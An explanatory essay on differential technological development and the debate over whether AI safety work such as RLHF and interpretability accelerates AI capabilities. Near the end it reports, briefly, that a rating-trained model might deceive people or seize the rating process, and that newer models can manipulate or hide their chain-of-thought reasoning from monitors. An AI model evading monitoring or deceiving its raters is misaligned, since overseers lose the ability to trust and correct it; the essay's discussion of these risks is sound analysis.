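# Differential technological development and whether AI safety research speeds up AI

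## What is differential technological development, and why was it applied to AI?

Differential technological development is the principle that when dangerous technologies can't be reliably stopped, people should slow them down and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, mostly with nanotechnology and engineered diseases in mind. Writers worried about artificial intelligence adopted the principle over the following decade, and it became a standard argument for funding research on AI safety. The argument is that if very powerful AI is going to arrive whatever anyone does, people should learn how to make it safe before it arrives.

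Work that makes an AI system safer often makes it more useful as well, and useful systems attract money. Researchers have disputed for years whether safety work therefore speeds up the development of the dangerous AI it is meant to guard against.

A system's *capabilities* are what it can do across ordinary tasks such as writing, programming or planning, whatever anyone uses it for. *Alignment* means getting a system to pursue what its designers or users intend. A very capable system can be badly aligned, which makes it good at achieving the wrong thing. *Safety research* is all research meant to reduce harm from AI, including alignment but also, for instance, ways of catching people who misuse a model. *Timelines* are estimates of how long it will be until AI reaches a given level of capability, and someone with "short timelines" expects it soon. A *capabilities externality* is an increase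 in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of safety research. For example, a researcher might try to make a model follow instructions faithfully and find that it also solves more programming problems. The most disputed example is RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly.

### Bostrom's argument in 2002

The term "differential technological development" comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its potential. Bostrom starts from the premise that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, preventing its development is probably impossible. Because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, no ban could be fully enforced on technologies that need neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect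 ban is sometimes good enough, as with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, where a few violations do limited damage. But if the technology is a microscopic machine that copies itself in the wild, a single violation could wipe out humanity.

Bostrom's next premise is that people can still change how fast technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive, though he noted that the amount of influence depends on who "we" are. He concluded from these two premises that effort should go into speed and order, since that is where it can have an effect.

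The conclusion also depends on the order of inventions affecting how much danger people face, which Bostrom's nanotechnology example illustrates. He imagined an "assembler", a device that can build a wide range of objects to atomic precision from a design, some raw material and a supply of energy. Somebody with an assembler could build replicators that destroy the biosphere. Somebody could also build a sort of immune system against them, but that might well be harder, which could leave a dangerous period before the defences are ready. Humanity may survive if the defences are in place before many independent powers can make the replicators, but may not if the replicators come first. The order matters even more because a technology is extremely hard to take back once many people have it.

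Bostrom thought that funding defenders would not always be enough. If dangerous replicators were easy to build and an immune system against them was hard, he wanted states to restrict assemblers until countermeasures existed, and to use force against countries that refused to join if persuasion failed. His advice for biology was milder. He recommended promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He counted developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral, unless a responsible country makes them, because they then add to its lead over potential enemies.

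Surprisingly, given the later debate, in this paper Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth hurrying. He reasoned that people must face its dangers sooner or later anyway. If it arrived early, it could advise on policy and speed up progress in nanotechnology, which would shorten the time between the arrival of replicators and of defences against them. Nanotechnology arriving first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

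The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts the step about the gap because superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He also suspects that fashion influenced the classification, since people worried publicly about nanotechnology in 2002 and about AI in the 2020s. That is a fair warning about the principle as a whole, because anyone who applies it has to decide which technology is the threat and which is the protection. Bostrom's own classification looks odd to many people two decades later.

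### Order of arrival and coupled technologies

By the time of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom was treating AI as a main source of danger. In Chapter 14 he still prefers that superintelligence arrive before advanced nanotechnology, for much the same reason as before. A civilisation that gets nanotechnology first has to survive it and then survive superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can deal with the dangers of nanotechnology.

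The order in which technologies should arrive doesn't determine how soon they should arrive. To address timing, the book distinguishes two kinds of risk. A *state risk*, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as people remain in a vulnerable condition. A *step risk* comes from a transition, so waiting does not add to it and may reduce it if people use the time to prepare. Bostrom judged the risk of the step to superintelligence to be large compared with the risks that build up while waiting. If he is right, a later arrival is better, provided that superintelligence still precedes the other dangerous inventions and that somebody uses the delay to work out how to control it.

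The judgement also depends on whose interests count. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to part of the chapter, faster computer hardware is probably bad from an impersonal perspective, which gives weight to everyone who might ever live. It brings machine intelligence sooner, lets developers rely on brute force instead of understanding, and gives small, less careful projects a better chance. The guide says that someone who cares only about people already alive, by contrast, has a reason to want speed, because most of them will die within the century unless advanced technology saves them.

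The chapter also adds the idea of *technology coupling*. Two technologies are coupled when developing one tends strongly to lead to the other, either because the other is a necessary precursor or an obvious next step. Anyone who promotes a technology is therefore also responsible for any coupled technologies that result.

Bostrom works through the example of whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a working copy of it on a computer. This needs very sophisticated equipment but no deep new theory of intelligence. It seems safer than building an AI from scratch because people would understand an emulation's performance better, it would inherit human motives, and the takeoff (the climb from roughly human ability to superintelligence) might be slower. The reading-group guide raises doubts about each of these reasons. Nobody knows how an emulation would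 behave once someone started modifying it. Human motives are often not very nice, and a copy good enough to be economically useful might be too crude to preserve them. A slower takeoff leaves more time to respond, but it also makes it more likely that many rival powers share control of the outcome, which Bostrom thought was bad.

Even if emulation is safer, a push towards it could backfire. Long before anyone can copy a whole brain, neuroscientists will have learned a good deal about how parts of it work, and engineers can use that knowledge to build *neuromorphic AI*, machines that are only loosely brain-like. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that emulation efforts would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before they produced even a distorted copy of a mind. He regarded neuromorphic AI as the least safe of the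 three routes. Eth (2017), a physicist who compared the three routes, describes neuromorphic AI as messier than AI built from the ground up.

Emulation would probably also lead to a second transition, because emulations or their owners could go on to build ordinary AI. That transition might be less dangerous, since fast-thinking emulations would be closer in ability to the machines they had to control, but it would still add to the total risk.

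To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI built from scratch has a 25% chance of causing catastrophe, emulation has a 5% chance, and the later transition from emulations to AI has a 15% chance. The total risk of the emulation route is then about 19% (5%, plus 15% of the remaining 95%), less than the 25% for AI built from scratch. But suppose also that neuromorphic AI has a 40% chance of causing catastrophe, and that pushing for emulation sometimes produces neuromorphic AI instead. The push then reduces the overall risk only if emulation arrives first more than about 72% of the time. Below that, funding emulation would increase the risk, even though the emulation route is safer when it succeeds.

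Large language models arrived before anybody emulated a human brain, so the practical question about emulation is now much less urgent. But critics of AI safety research make an argument with the same structure. They say that alignment research can produce more capable AI as a by-product, just as emulation research could produce neuromorphic AI.

### Differential intellectual progress

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) that a good outcome might depend on solving certain problems in decision theory (how an agent ought to choose) and value theory (what it ought to want) before anyone builds the first advanced AI. Solutions to these problems are not technologies in the narrow sense, so they proposed a broader principle that includes Bostrom's as a special case. They called it *differential intellectual progress* and defined it as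 prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over intellectual progress that increases it.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that compared the various terms, quotes the recommendation for AI, which was that progress on the scientific, philosophical and technological problems of AI safety should outpace progress on AI capability. The aim was for people to build safe superhuman AI before any other kind. Muehlhauser repeated the advice in a short book, *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (2013).

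Differential technological development concerns relative speed, so one could pursue it either by holding capabilities back or by leaving them alone and pushing safety harder. Convergence Analysis tentatively prefers the second approach, partly because people like technology, funding and open knowledge, and will resist attempts to restrict them. Most AI safety research has followed this approach, which is also the one where externalities matter most. If a year of safety work moves safety forward by two units and capabilities by one, the ratio of safety to capabilities improves, but the deadline for making AI safe comes closer. The definition does not settle whether that is a good trade.

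The wider version also extends beyond engineering. The essayist Brian Tomasik, for example, used it to suggest speeding up the social sciences and the spread of cosmopolitan attitudes relative to technology as a whole. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into a policy principle that governments and funders should delay technologies that increase risk and advance those that make the risky ones safer, defend against them or substitute for them, as low-emission energy does for fossil fuels. They add that this works only where someone can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing.

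### Can anyone separate the useful from the dangerous?

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on nuclear weapons and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, considered and rejected this kind of policy nearly half a century before Bostrom's paper. Von Neumann (1955) argued in *Can we survive technology* that the techniques that create dangers are useful, or closely related to useful ones, and that the most useful can be the most destabilising. He wrote that it is never possible to "separate the lions from the lambs". As evidence, he cited the attempt to keep military science apart from open science, which he thought succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. He thought a division of any field into useful and harmful subjects would probably break down within a decade.

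He also argued that when harmful techniques are close to useful ones and have military value, whoever breaks a ban on them gains an advantage. A ban would therefore need worldwide enforcement, and he thought a world with an authority capable of that would already have solved its international problems.

The best reply is that von Neumann's own figures may not be so discouraging. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, the economist Matt Clancy (2024) points out that several years of differential development, which von Neumann seems to have thought feasible, could be very valuable if AI is about to transform society. Clancy is writing about engineered pandemics, and his reasoning matches Bostrom's about intervals. Delaying the means of attack by a few years matters if defences are developed during those years.

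Von Neumann granted that gaining a few years may be important for military secrets, but insisted that a separation of useful from harmful technology would have to last. Whether he was right depends on what happens when the separation ends. A population vaccinated in the meantime is permanently better off, but the lasting benefit is less clear with AI. An alignment method remains available once found, but it protects only against systems whose builders use it, and Nielsen notes that aligning one's own system does nothing to align an enemy's.

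Clancy's reply answers the claim that protective research gets only a brief lead over dangerous research. It doesn't work when the same research is both protective and dangerous, because then there is no lead. This is rarely the case for vaccines and bioweapons, and researchers have tried to measure how often it is the case in AI.

### Are bans really hopeless?

Nielsen disputes another part of the argument, the premise that commercially valuable technologies are almost impossible to stop. He compares a ban to the locks on his house, which would not keep out a determined burglar but are worth having. His historical example is nuclear power. Opposition did not stop it as a whole, but plausibly stopped or long delayed certain types of nuclear technology that had large commercial potential. This did not require a legal ban, because opponents made development so expensive that companies did not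 pursue it.

Nielsen argues that a technology's commercial potential is not fixed, because public sentiment, among other things, can change it radically. He is responding to a possible objection that a technology nobody can afford to develop has no large commercial potential, and so is not a counterexample. His response seems right, and it means that engineering facts alone cannot establish Bostrom's first premise.

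Bostrom's original wording offers a better answer. He limited his claim about watertight bans to technologies that need no rare materials or large plants, and nuclear power needs both. He also said that imperfect regulation is enough for some technologies, but not for those where a single breach is fatal. The nuclear example therefore shows that public opposition can slow a conspicuous industry, but not that it could stop self-replicating machines.

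Frontier AI looks more like nuclear power than Bostrom's premise would suggest. Training the strongest models takes enormous teams and resources, and Nielsen mentions that ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips, which the United States has used to restrict sales to China. But he also observes that tiny teams can often outperform a frontier system a few years later. Restrictions on the frontier could therefore delay AI development by years, but not permanently. That is a reason to treat bans and delays as part of differential development, which has always included slowing some technologies, rather than as an alternative to it.

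Nielsen's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that people disagree about which technologies are protective, and each side tends to find its own answer obvious. Many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, though apparently defensive, would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Bostrom listed surveillance among the risk-reducing technologies, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. He doubts that the category is defined well enough to guide funding over the long run, and recommends that independent people keep re-evaluating anything given that label.

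### A case from 2026

The AI company Anthropic has since applied a version of the principle to computer security, where attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws. In April 2026 it held back its new model Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. This closely follows Bostrom's sequence of defence before proliferation. The defenders' head start lasted only about two months. On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

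## Did RLHF speed up AI more than it made AI safer?

OpenAI's safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback because they worried about badly aligned AI. Five years later, the company used the technique to train ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment.

### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to increase a numerical score, called the reward. Games come with a score, but nobody knows how to write one down for cleaning a table or giving good advice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned the score from people instead. Their programs played Atari games and controlled simulated robots, while a person watched pairs of clips a second or two long and picked the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and its predictions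 served as the reward for training the programs. With about an hour of a person's time, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The researchers, who worked mainly at OpenAI and DeepMind, were concerned from the start that a system given a crude score would maximise it without doing what people want. But they also wrote that removing the need for a ready-made score would greatly expand the possible impact of reinforcement learning.

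OpenAI's safety team then moved on to language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, a model that had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages. They trained the new model, InstructGPT, in three stages.

In the first stage, contractors from a team of about 40 wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. In the second, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same request, and a reward model learned from the rankings. It gives each answer a number r, and the difference between two numbers determines how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other:

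P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two options have equal numbers, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-numbered option a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Chess ratings work in much the same way. Training adjusts the numbers until they fit the contractors' choices.

In the third stage, the language model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the language model to score higher. The reward model only approximates what people like, so a language model trained against it for too long can learn to give bad answers that score well. To limit this, OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the language model strayed far from the earlier version trained by imitation.

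### What InstructGPT gained

When the researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced more story requests, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions.

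The small model wasn't necessarily more capable than the large one. GPT-3 could perform many of the same tasks if someone prompted it carefully, so a good part of the gain came from getting the model to use abilities it already had. Paying customers may not care whether a model has gained new abilities or is making better use of old ones. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed, and Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. This is a good argument for alignment research, but investors could also take it as a reason to fund AI products.

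RLHF at first lowered performance on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a kind of loss researchers call an *alignment tax*. OpenAI removed most of it by mixing in some of the original kind of training. Ouyang and colleagues wanted the tax to be low so that developers would have no reason to prefer unaligned models, but a low tax also makes companies more willing to use the method to improve their products.

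The safety gains were uneven. On tasks where the answer should draw only on supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful ones, but no fewer without that request. When researchers asked for toxic text, it was more toxic than GPT-3, as one would expect from a model that had learned to follow instructions. OpenAI had prioritized helpfulness over avoiding harm during training, and the researchers thought that obeying harmful instructions was perhaps the models' greatest limitation.

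### Scaling inside the safety team

RLHF needs a language model good enough to learn from human feedback. Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, said in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. He and other safety researchers worked with Alec Radford, who had started OpenAI's GPT models, to train increasingly large versions, up to 1.5 billion parameters. One of Amodei's teams developed "scaling laws", which describe how performance improves as models get more computing power and data.

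In a later conversation among Anthropic's founders, Amodei called RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because earlier models weren't smart enough for it. He agreed with Chris Olah, another founder, that the scaling work took place in the safety team partly because its members thought forecasting AI trends would get them taken seriously about safety.

These recollections come from people whose company is built on the idea that safety and scaling belong together, so they have some reason to remember it this way. Radford's first GPT model had no connection with alignment, and somebody would surely have tried larger versions. Still, if the recollections are even partly right, the safety team's largest contribution to capabilities was probably the larger models, not the feedback. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, has come close to saying this. He thinks the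 main argument that this work did harm is about safety-minded people helping to train language models, not about RLHF.

### Christiano's defence

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. According to OpenAI (2022), it was trained with InstructGPT's method, plus conversations in which human trainers played both the user and the assistant. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Some people in AI safety had argued for a couple of years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models, and they now seemed to have been right.

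In a defence published in early 2023, Christiano argued that it's hard to work productively on the more difficult alignment problems until somebody has built the basic solution. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in how it might fail in more powerful systems. Once RLHF existed, people could study its failures instead of guessing at them. More ambitious proposals need the same parts. In *debate*, for instance, AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge an answer, and the person's judgement still has to become a training signal.

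He also thought the harm was small. By his account, imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF, so RLHF made little difference to revenue at the time, and companies would have developed it anyway once it made more of a difference. He expected safety researchers' accidental contribution to AI progress to be small because they were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up.

If others would have developed RLHF anyway, its safety benefits would have come anyway too. Christiano answered that getting things sooner is the main effect anything has in science. That seems to help the critics, because the commercial effects would also come sooner. But he maintained that the safety team did the work before it mattered commercially. In that case, researchers got a few extra years to study RLHF, while the products arrived about when they would have anyway. This position is consistent, but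 it requires the timing of the products to depend very little on the earlier research, and ChatGPT's developers used that research directly.

Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an *overhang*, unused potential for progress that builds up during a delay and can later be released quickly. People would have gone on underestimating language models, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they noticed. He expected most effective safety work to happen when researchers could study systems close to being dangerous, so he cared more about slow progress later than early on. He thought these effects would cancel most of the benefit of avoiding RLHF.

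Christiano later made what he called a wild guess about his own effect. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, though not the top 10, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period. That comes to a few days over three or four years.

### How much did ChatGPT speed things up?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was unconvinced. He estimated that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it raised OpenAI's value and started a race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. He also doubted that other companies were about to develop RLHF. Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, whose staff had largely come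 from OpenAI.

Christiano thought the $10 billion was unreasonable until Habryka explained how he had calculated it. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including what large technology companies spend internally. He guessed that the total could vary by about half depending on events, and that half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, depended on how well particular products did. To reach $10 billion, ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of this, which seemed plausible for the most successful AI product yet.

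Christiano was probably willing to agree because, with investment defined so broadly, $10 billion was only 2–5% of the total. He estimated that an increase of that size would bring very advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He guessed that the release of ChatGPT as a whole brought it forward by one to four weeks.

Habryka replied that the extra money would go much more directly towards general AI than most AI investment does, and guessed that this made each dollar three to five times as harmful. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. His own estimate of the speedup was 8 to 16 weeks. He worried at least as much about the number of competitors, because AI would be harder to regulate with both Google and Microsoft committed to it.

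The disagreement began over $10 billion and ended over whether the release of ChatGPT sped up AI by about one month or about four. Neither man could measure any of the inputs to these estimates. RLHF was only one part of that release, but Habryka gave it at least half the credit, so its share would be at least four to eight weeks on his numbers.

### RLHF, the chat window and the base model

ChatGPT combined RLHF with a free, simple chat interface and a stronger base model from the GPT-3.5 series. InstructGPT provides the cleanest evidence about RLHF because the base model stayed the same. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the version trained only by imitation about 73% of the time. This clear improvement suggests that Christiano's "nearly as well" was an overstatement, although the test didn't measure whether customers would pay.

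He relied instead on two later models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* reported that text-davinci-003 used RLHF, while text-davinci-002 had learned by imitating human-written answers and highly rated model outputs. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the newer model was only modestly better. This is weak evidence about human feedback as a whole, because the older model also learned from answers that people had rated highly. The comparison tests at most the reinforcement learning step, and OpenAI may also have changed the training data.

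The interface clearly mattered. John Schulman, who led the team that developed ChatGPT, told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that he thought it caught on because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, and perhaps to a small extent because it invented fewer facts. Thirty or forty friends and relatives had tested it before its release and liked it, but they didn't rave about it. OpenAI's customers had been using InstructGPT for months without nearly as much public excitement, so RLHF alone was evidently not enough to cause it.

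But ease of use partly depends on RLHF. A chat window is easy to use only if the model answers plain requests, and a company will keep it open to the public only if the model doesn't embarrass the company too often. Habryka's side cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which behaved much worse than ChatGPT in February 2023. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had used imitation without RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft had done the imitation badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not.

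Christiano thought that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their base models were far weaker. He may well be right, but that doesn't show that RLHF was unimportant. If ChatGPT needed all three ingredients, removing any one would have removed most of the effect, so it makes little sense to divide the credit among them. We can still ask how long it would have taken somebody to supply the missing ingredient. The interface would probably have taken a few months, since OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT, and Christiano thought that GPT-4's release would have alerted the public anyway. The delay is much harder to estimate for RLHF, because GPT-4 used it too.

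### Would others have done it anyway?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, disputed Christiano's defence. It argued that people find obvious ideas quickly only in markets where many well-informed competitors are looking for them. Few researchers worked at the frontier of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so an idea that seems obvious to a safety researcher might not have been found for years. This fits Habryka's observation that other laboratories hadn't built RLHF systems.

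Conjecture also argued that small early advances have large later effects because progress compounds. Commenters on the essay objected that this doesn't follow. Suppose that capabilities double every year and a discovery raises them by 10%. The rest of the field would have made the same gain in about seven weeks, so every later milestone arrives seven weeks sooner, whether the discovery came one year or ten years before it. The early step that Conjecture's graph presented as small was equivalent to a third to a half of the time remaining.

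One commenter suggested that the claim might hold if growth were faster than exponential, and it does in a simple model where the growth rate rises in proportion to capabilities (dC/dt = kC²). In that model, a 10% jump in capabilities cuts the remaining time by about 9%, which is eleven months if ten years remain and one month if one year remains. Conjecture didn't argue that AI is on such a curve, and said the graph was only meant to make people think about compounding.

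A better point in the essay is that small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher excuses their own. A few days each from a hundred people would come to most of a year. Christiano's figure is probably far above the average, since he counted himself among the hundred most influential people, but one person's estimate still can't settle the question for a whole field.

Conjecture replied that using up the overhang, a model's unused potential, itself advances capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Conjecture said that a small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread, and that laboratories began training models to use it once it was public. By this account, the technique's obscurity had slowed progress. A commenter disputed the history, arguing that the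 technique became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it.

Another commenter tried to quantify the overhang argument. Suppose making AI look a year more advanced today brings dangerous AI only half a year closer, because hardware, training new researchers and building products also take time. If a year near the end is worth twice as much for safety as a year now, the loss and the gain cancel. The commenter thought faster progress had probably been good on balance until around GPT-3 and bad afterwards.

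The example leaves out a condition that another participant in the discussion added. Closing an overhang is clearly good only if it would almost certainly have closed anyway and closing it doesn't attract more money and people. ChatGPT attracted a great deal of both. The overhang argument is therefore a better defence of the RLHF research that safety teams did in 2017, when few people were paying attention, than of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022.

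### Reasoning models and the safety benefit

In the third stage of RLHF, software can supply the reward instead of people when the task is a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass tests. The rest of the procedure can stay much the same. AI companies use this method to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described training its R1 model using a variant of PPO with automatic checks on mathematics and code. At a later stage, it added reward models based on human preferences to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

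The investment estimates from 2023 don't include RLHF's effect on reasoning models, so they may be too low. OpenAI's safety team had to build a lot of infrastructure in 2018 and 2019 to train language models with reinforcement learning, and RLHF gave companies years of practice before reasoning models appeared. But PPO was a general-purpose algorithm, and any company that wanted better results in mathematics had a strong reason to try rewarding correct answers. RLHF probably made reasoning models arrive somewhat sooner, though it isn't clear how much.

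The safety benefit is just as hard to estimate, and neither Christiano nor Habryka expressed it in weeks. RLHF made models more truthful and easier to direct. But it depends on people telling good outputs from bad ones, which gets harder as the work becomes more advanced. Jan Leike, who worked on both the 2017 paper and InstructGPT, told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that OpenAI used RLHF to align its current models but that he did not think it would scale. On the Dwarkesh Podcast the same year, Christiano described one way it could fail. A system trained to get high ratings might learn to pursue the ratings themselves, and then deceive people or seize control of the rating process when it could get away with it.

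From the beginning, Christiano expected simple RLHF to run into trouble. He wanted it mainly as a first step towards methods such as debate, so much of its value for safety depended on how soon those methods followed. He says that most of them didn't work well even with GPT-3, and that he had underestimated the model size they needed by a factor of about 100. He considers this the most convincing argument against the value of his early work, since researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on approaches that worked with smaller models.

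## Can progress in safety be separated from progress in capabilities?

Some critics think that nearly all practical alignment research speeds up AI the way RLHF does, by making AI systems better products.

### Alignment as product development

*Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) compares ChatGPT with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that people could easily get to do terrible things. Nielsen thinks that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, newspapers would still be mentioning AI briefly on page 19. He also compares alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Without those systems there would be no nuclear threat, because nobody would build bombs that exploded at random.

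The argument combines two effects. Alignment can make a model better at tasks, for instance when the model starts following instructions. It can also make a model more acceptable without changing its abilities, for instance when the model stops insulting customers. Nielsen means both, since he says alignment makes systems easier to build on and more palatable to governments. The second effect is harder for researchers to avoid, because a method for refusing dangerous requests may be what persuades a company to release a model, even if it doesn't improve the model's mathematics.

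The AI researcher Andrew Critch also thinks that advances in safety and alignment almost always shorten AI timelines, partly because companies can ship products sooner when AI does what users want and build internal tools sooner when it does what developers want. Internal tools can speed up AI development without any sales. For example, a coding assistant that follows instructions can help its developers write the next model, which Critch notes was once science fiction and is now standard practice.

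### Whether faster means less safe

Critch treats the effect on timelines and the effect on safety as separate questions. He thinks shorter timelines could sometimes make people safer, for example by preventing an overhang of computing power. He was also happy that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public start dealing with AI. So someone can accept that alignment research speeds up AI without opposing the research.

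Critch worries about who will use the results of safety research. A model that obeys its user will also obey a user who wants help building something dangerous, and a truthful model will answer that user's questions accurately. He concludes that no technical advance is safe in itself and researchers have to think through how people will apply their ideas. He admits he has no simple rule for doing this.

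In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that alignment research may make catastrophe more likely even if it succeeds. A superintelligence under perfect human control could still help people find cheap ways to kill enormous numbers of others, such as an engineered virus. Guardrails on one system don't prevent this, because other people can remove them or build systems without them. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful with pandemic agents. Nielsen would rather people strengthen governance and defences outside the AI companies.

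This argument works only if such weapons are possible, defences arrive too late, and alignment research brings the danger forward by a meaningful amount. Christiano and Habryka disagreed by a factor of about four on the last point, even for the release of ChatGPT. The other two points have little to do with alignment research. Someone who thinks losing control of AI is the main danger can therefore accept Nielsen's claim about speed and still consider the research worth doing. Nielsen himself was torn in 2023, because he also thought researchers make the most progress when they can test ideas on real systems.

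### OpenAI's position

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued for pursuing safety and capabilities together because progress in one is connected to progress in the other. It called talking about them separately a "false dichotomy" and said that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. It added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. Without that condition, the position would justify almost any capabilities research, but OpenAI didn't say how it would measure the ratio.

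OpenAI's chief scientist was less comfortable three years later. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) still describes progress on alignment and monitoring as "very intertwined" with general progress. RLHF was a safety technique that helped create useful assistants. Advances in reasoning models, in turn, made *chain-of-thought monitoring* possible, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, to look for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI rewards models for their results and tries not to supervise the reasoning itself, so that the models have no direct incentive to hide anything there.

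According to Pachocki, OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Newer models mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that the company does have to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything out. Growth in capabilities made the method possible and is now weakening it. Pachocki warns that alignment may not outpace general intelligence by enough, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

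### From induction heads to H3

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, looks easier to separate from capabilities because it doesn't train the model to do anything. Critch thinks it still speeds up development, since developers who understand a model can improve it faster. The usual example of interpretability research contributing to capabilities is an architecture called H3.

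Most language models are Transformers, which use attention to compare each token (a word or piece of a word) with earlier ones. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the computation this takes. *State space models* instead keep a running summary of the text, and doubling the length only slightly more than doubles their computation. In 2022 they were noticeably worse at language than Transformers.

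Around that time, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described *induction heads*, parts of a Transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. If a text has already mentioned Ada Lovelace, an induction head can help the model continue a second "Ada" with "Lovelace". They argued that this kind of copying explains most of a Transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

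In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used this idea to find out what state space models lacked. In one task, a model read a string of symbols containing a special marker. When the marker appeared again, the model had to recall the symbol that had followed it the first time. Two existing state space models scored 36% and 7%, while attention scored 100%. In a second task, the model read pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and then had to give the number paired with "a". The same two state space models scored 86% and 78%, still below attention.

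Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models had trouble recalling what followed an event and comparing distant tokens, so they designed H3 to do both. One component keeps a short queue of recent tokens, a second stores information for the rest of the text, and multiplying signals lets the model compare tokens. H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tasks. The models were also compared on ordinary web text by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. H3 scored 21.0, close to a Transformer's 20.6, while the older models had scored 24.0 and 24.9. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers beat the Transformer with 19.6.

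So interpretability research did inform a more capable architecture, but it is unclear how much this sped up AI. In *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter said that other papers had credited interpretability with similar advances, but that none of these had contributed to state-of-the-art models. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state space models, gives H3 more importance, as the first of these models to close most of the gap with attention and a step towards a later design called Mamba. But the part of H3 that the survey describes as a direct ancestor of later methods is FlashConv, which runs the calculations efficiently on graphics chips and has no obvious connection to induction heads.

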